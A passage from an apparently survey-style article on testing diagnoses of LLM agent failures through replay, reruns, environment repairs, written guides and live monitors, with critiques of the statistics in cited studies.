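| False premise | The agent wrote that the invoice code was wrong, and edited it without testing that code separately |
| Ignored the test output | The output named `tax.py`, but the agent never opened that file |
| Forgot an earlier finding | The finding from step 5 was still in the agent's input at step 15, but its edit conflicted with it |
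| Became confused | The agent rewrote the same function four times and twice restored an earlier version |

Published categories can be reworded in the same way. The errors that *Failure as a Process* classed as epistemic could be described as cases where the agent had the information it needed but acted against it. A trace can show that this happened, but usually not whether the agent ignored, forgot or misread the information. In the `sudo` run, the agent wrote down its wrong conclusion, but the trace still can't show whether that conclusion caused its later actions.

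Behavioural labels are longer and harder to count, and a developer still has to guess the cause before choosing a fix. Researchers can record that guess separately, along with a result that would count against it. For the shop run, the label could be "edited `invoice.py` after an error from `tax.py`", and the guess could be that the agent had misread the error. If the agent still edits `invoice.py` after someone corrects its thought, the guess is probably wrong.

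## Whether fixing the diagnosed fault makes the run succeed

If an agent failed because it misread a test result, it should succeed more often when someone corrects the misreading and changes nothing else. Rerunning the agent with such a correction is the strongest test of a diagnosis, because the record of a finished run can't show which mistakes caused the failure.

### How replay works

In a replay, researchers restore a run to a saved step, change one thing and let the same agent continue. They have to restore both the agent's context (everything in the model's input at that step) and its environment, such as the files or the website's database. They run the agent from that step several times with the change and several times without it.

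Suppose someone replays the shop run from just before the agent edited `invoice.py`, 20 times in each of three versions. These results are invented:

| Agent's thought before the edit | Successful reruns |
|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 20 |
| Corrected to blame `tax.py` | 15 of 20 |
| Reworded, but still blames the invoice code | 7 of 20 |

The correction raised the success rate from 30% to 75%. Comparing the 15 successes with the one original failure would exaggerate the correction's effect, because this agent sometimes recovers without help. The result of the third version, a placebo, suggests that rewriting the thought helped only when the new thought pointed to the right file.

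One successful rerun is weak evidence that the correction worked, because an agent that succeeds 30% of the time from the saved step has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five unchanged reruns. Even five reruns of each version are too few to show whether the correction helped in a single case. For example, an agent might succeed four times with the correction and once without it. If the correction had no effect, at least four of the five successes would still fall among the corrected reruns about 10% of the time. Researchers therefore usually combine the results from many failed runs.

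Even a clear improvement doesn't show what had gone wrong. A thought that names `tax.py` could make the run succeed whether the agent had misread the test output or ignored it. Giving the agent the reference patch would make almost any run succeed without revealing why it had failed, so a small, specific change is better evidence about the cause.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to score models that diagnose failures. The diagnosing model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The score is

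repair = success rate with the new action - success rate with the original action

with five reruns for each rate. The software removes any free-text explanation from the new action, so the diagnosing model can't simply send the agent a plan.

The tasks take place in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds and correct stock records. Canale and Soulis kept 62 failures from which the agent rarely recovered. When it repeated its original action, it succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. The best of 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between models were not statistically clear. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

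A single action can therefore often turn a persistent failure into a success. The choice of step also mattered, since one strong model scored 17.1 points lower when it had to change the last step. Canale and Soulis give credit for any action that works, whether or not it corrects the earliest cause. This avoids penalizing a model for choosing a different step from a human annotator, but it also means that a high score doesn't show that the model found the root cause.

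### Restoring the same situation

A replay can mislead if the restored run differs from the original in ways the researchers didn't intend. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested for such differences in an environment where tools failed at random. They used a fixed program in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states and restored several copies of each. Copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run for nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. When the researchers saved this position as well, every copy matched the original.

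Researchers who compared the copies only with one another would have missed the problem. It didn't change any final result in this test, but it might with a language model that reacts differently to each tool failure. Canale and Soulis avoid the problem by using an environment without randomness. Before making a change, they re-execute every earlier action and check that each result is identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such measured match rate in the earlier replay methods they reviewed.

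Changing only the context can also create an unrealistic mismatch. If researchers remove a mistaken edit from the agent's record but not from the files, the agent continues with a history that doesn't match the code. To measure the full effect of the mistake, they need to restart the run from before the mistake or correct both the record and the files.

A rerun can't always match the original run exactly, since providers' models can give different outputs for the same input and a live website may have changed. Researchers can still compare many reruns with and without the repair, if both sets start from equivalent conditions. Even a close match doesn't show whether a repair works. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats these as separate questions and examines only which restored states are suitable for later analysis.

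### Saving a correct patch and confirming the right file

Kim and colleagues tested two remedies in *Coherence Collapse*, the revised version of the *TRAJEVAL* study. The first, for agents that write a correct fix and later spoil it, was a proposed checkpoint that saves a patch once it passes the tests.

The evidence is that all five intermediate patches identical to the reference patch passed the tests. This result was almost guaranteed, because the benchmark's tests must accept the reference patch. The evidence also doesn't include any runs in which an agent had a checkpoint.

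A real checkpoint would also have to detect when a patch is correct. The fail-to-pass tests would do this, but SWE-bench hides them from the agent, and the project's other tests can't confirm that the bug is gone. The agent would need a good test of its own. Kim and colleagues estimate that testing after every relevant edit could require running tests 10 to 40 times as often. They estimate that checkpoints could recover at most 30 runs, or about 3% of the 914 wrong-repair failures.

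The second remedy was to tell the agent when it had opened a relevant file. In one version, the software used the reference patch to decide which files were relevant. This raised GPT-5's success rate by 4.6 points, a statistically significant gain, but a developer with a new bug has no reference patch. In the other version, a file counted as relevant if at least three of six other models had opened it while working on the same task.

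With this second kind of feedback, GPT-5 solved 69.0% of the 500 tasks, up from 66.0%, gaining 39 tasks and losing 24. If the feedback had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). The result is promising but inconclusive, and with 500 tasks the study had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true three-point gain. Some of the losses may have come from bad advice, because only about half of the files the models agreed on were in the reference patch.

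Both versions gave feedback only after the agent had opened a file, so neither could directly help an agent that never found the right one. The gain from the reference-based version therefore suggests that some agents reach the right file but then leave it or doubt that it matters. Comparing the newly solved tasks with their original failure labels would test this more directly, and would show whether the feedback helped with misplaced edits, as expected, or with another kind of failure.

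### Repairing the environment or the scaffold

Some diagnoses are easier to test because they identify something missing from the agent's environment. Transluce used its tool Docent to read GPT-4o's traces on InterCode, a benchmark used to assess the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The agent had tried to use software packages that were not installed. Installing them raised its success rate from 68.6% to 78%, which removed about 30% of its failures.

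This is one of the better examples because the change was small and followed directly from the diagnosis. Transluce's summary doesn't include the number of runs under each condition, so part of the gain may be due to chance. The missing packages can't explain the remaining 22% of failures.

*What we've learned from analyzing hundreds of AI web agent traces* (Invariant Labs, 2024) is an early example for web agents. The company studied SteP, then the leading agent on WebArena, on the map and shop-administration sites. It searched for runs where the agent repeated the same action many times, then compared the page before and after each repetition.

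In one run, the agent searched a map for "Carnegie Music Hall" and then for "bar near Carnegie Music Hall". The scaffold inserted the new text into the old text instead of replacing it. Each further attempt made the query more garbled, and the agent had no action that could clear the search box. In other runs, the agent kept clicking a dropdown menu because the interface didn't let it choose an option.

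Invariant Labs changed the typing action to clear the box first and added an action for choosing from a menu. Someone who labelled these runs "stuck in a loop" might have blamed the model instead. Invariant Labs also told the agent not to invent personal details, and not to answer from the shop's front page when a question concerned a particular period.

| WebArena site | SteP | Revised agent |
|---|---|---|
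| Map | 30% | 46% |
| Shop administration | 24% | 31% |

These gains don't measure the effect of the repairs alone, because Invariant Labs also replaced the original model, GPT-4o, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it reports did better. Running the new model with and without the repairs would have separated the two effects. The diagnosis of the typing fault is still convincing, because the page text shows the old and new queries joined together.

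The test of SWE-agent's syntax checker was better controlled, because Yang and colleagues removed only that component and kept the same model. But the results differed by only nine tasks out of 300, so chance could account for some of the difference.

### Giving a web agent instructions

If web agents fail because they don't know how to use a site, written instructions should help. Gan and colleagues tested this with Guide Text, the written hints from their WebArena-Lite audit. Each guide describes useful routes through the site, the fields to fill in and the points to check, but doesn't give the answer. For a question about January's best-selling products, the steps might be to open the bestsellers report, set the period to a month and enter the dates.

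Limited to 25 steps, GPT-5.5 solved 20 tasks only with the guide and 14 only without it (p = 0.392). With 15 steps, the figures were 8 and 5 (p = 0.549). Both differences could be due to chance.

The study also has an accidental control, because 22 of the 165 tasks had no guide. At 15 steps, two of these tasks (9%) changed outcome between the two conditions, one in each direction. Of the 143 tasks with a guide, 11 (8%) changed, with seven gains and four losses, so outcomes changed about as often with a guide as without one. Gan and colleagues note that the net gain came entirely from tasks with a guide, but a net gain of three tasks is too small to separate the guide's effect from chance.

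Guides may still be useful, perhaps more for filling in a long form than for finding a fact. At 25 steps, the agent with a guide gained five successes on tasks that required an action and three on mixed tasks, but lost two on tasks that asked for information. For many runs, though, a guide was evidently not enough, since 32 of the agent's 102 failures with one still came from scrolling up and down.

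### Correcting an agent during a run

Liu and colleagues used their graphs to correct software agents while the agents worked. Their monitor checked for three problems: repeated cycles of actions, skipped phases, as when an agent submitted without a check, and long periods in one phase. For cycles and skipped phases, it deleted the agent's latest step from the record and sent a short message, such as an instruction to summarize what was failing and choose one decisive next step. For long periods in one phase, it kept the step and added advice.

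The test of the monitor in SWE-agent covered 86 task-model pairs in which the problem had appeared in at least two of three ordinary reruns.

| Model | Cases | Solved without monitor | Solved with monitor | Average steps without | Average steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41 | 28 |
| Devstral | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 100 | 40 |

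The gains of 6.9 to 23.5 points correspond to about ten extra solved cases in total. They also depend on an uneven comparison, because a case without the monitor counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all the reruns that showed the problem, while with the monitor the agent apparently had to succeed only once, in a single run.

Suppose an agent solves a task 40% of the time and the monitor has no effect. The agent has a 16% chance of succeeding in both of two ordinary reruns and a 40% chance of succeeding in one monitored run, so the monitor would seem to add 24 percentage points. Liu and colleagues could fix this by reporting the average success rate of the ordinary reruns.

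Cycles of repeated actions appeared in every unmonitored case but in fewer than 10% of monitored ones. This drop is also hard to interpret because the monitor deleted repeated steps from the record, so some cycles may have disappeared from the graph without any change in how the agent worked. Comparing the monitor with one that sent equally frequent but uninformative messages would show whether the diagnosis itself helped.

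Supervising a live run is also harder than repairing one that is known to have failed. Canale and Soulis tested this by letting models inspect each irreversible action, such as a refund, before it happened. Each supervisor could replace one action per run, and some of the runs would have succeeded without intervention. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing finished runs but the worst of five live supervisors. It scored 14.5 points lower when supervising runs live than when repairing the same runs afterwards. A model's ability to explain a failure afterwards may therefore be a poor guide to whether it can prevent one.

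### Trying again with a diagnosis

In *CodeTracer*, Li and colleagues used a method called reflective replay. After an agent failed a task, a model identified the stage where the run went wrong and collected evidence from the trace. The same agent then tried the task again with this diagnosis as a hint and the same limits on steps and tokens. They report higher success rates for all five models they tested.

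Their method differs from the replay described above because the agent starts again instead of continuing from a saved step. The results must therefore be compared with fresh attempts made without the diagnosis. Every run in the sample had failed, so some would probably succeed on a second attempt even if nothing changed, and how many would do so depends on the agent and the task. Canale and Soulis cite a study called SymTrace in which unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of failures, but success is much less predictable on some coding benchmarks. Li and colleagues refer to an unassisted baseline but don't make clear whether it was a fresh attempt.

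A hint could also help even if its diagnosis is wrong. The agent may check its work more carefully after getting one, or simply learn that its first approach failed. Fewer than half of the steps *CodeTracer* flagged matched the ones human annotators considered faulty, so many hints probably contained mistakes. The researchers could test whether accuracy matters by giving some agents a hint about the wrong step.

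REFLECT (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a control of this kind. It inserts a repair message at the suspected step and reruns the agent from there. It also tests placebo messages and messages at the wrong step. But according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the main reruns used a temperature of 0 and the controls a temperature of 0.2. Temperature affects how random a model's output is, so the two sets of reruns differed in more than the message. They add that REFLECT doesn't explain how it restores the earlier state or measure how closely the restored run matches the original.

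*AgenTracer* uses replay to label failed runs by teams of agents. An analysing model proposes corrections, and the results of the reruns identify the decisive error. The method also labels successful runs by injecting a fault into them. Together, these two approaches produced more than 2,000 labelled runs for training a smaller diagnostic model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report an objection from *Who&When Pro* that *AgenTracer* regenerates the whole run, so steps before the correction can change too. A success might then come from one of those earlier changes. Canale and Soulis note that neither *AgenTracer* nor REFLECT scores its results against a paired placebo at the same step.

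*DoVer* (2025) tests each proposed cause of a failure by editing a message or plan in the run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose a step again and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts, which helps find steps where chance mattered. This replay method has been shown to work only on artificial examples with known causes.

### Which diagnoses have held up

Diagnoses of faulty tools and missing software have the most convincing support, because the trace often shows how the fault blocks the agent and the repair changes little else. But neither the InterCode nor the Invariant Labs result includes the repeated, matched reruns needed to measure the size of the repair's effect.

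Experiments also support the claim that errors spread, though this evidence does not yet come from within ordinary SWE-bench runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in the same repository. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers reset the repository to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when the repository kept their earlier changes. The inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures. This shows damage to the code carrying over between tasks, which is easier to isolate than a mistaken belief carrying over between steps.

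*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why agents don't correct their own errors. It presented models with identical wrong claims, either as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or the model's memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims seemed to come from elsewhere, so they could often recognize errors that they let stand in their own reasoning. The test used single claims in mathematics and logic problems, so the result may not carry over to long coding runs.

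Behavioural diagnoses such as "repeats failed steps" have weaker support. Liu and colleagues' monitor shortened runs, but its effect on success is uncertain. Sandha and colleagues reduced repetition in one version of their model, but it did not solve more tasks. Repetition may often be a sign that the agent has failed to find a better step to try.

Researchers have run the fewest direct tests on labels that describe a missing ability or a misunderstanding. Mouseli and Moayedi showed by swapping reasoning that such tests are possible, at least for small models moving files. Similar experiments could determine why agents that fixed an error partway through succeeded more often in Kapoor and colleagues' study. The corrections may have caused the successes, or the agents may have made more corrections on easier tasks. To find out, researchers would have to restore runs to the point just after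 an error, prompt the agent to correct it in some reruns but not others, and compare the results.
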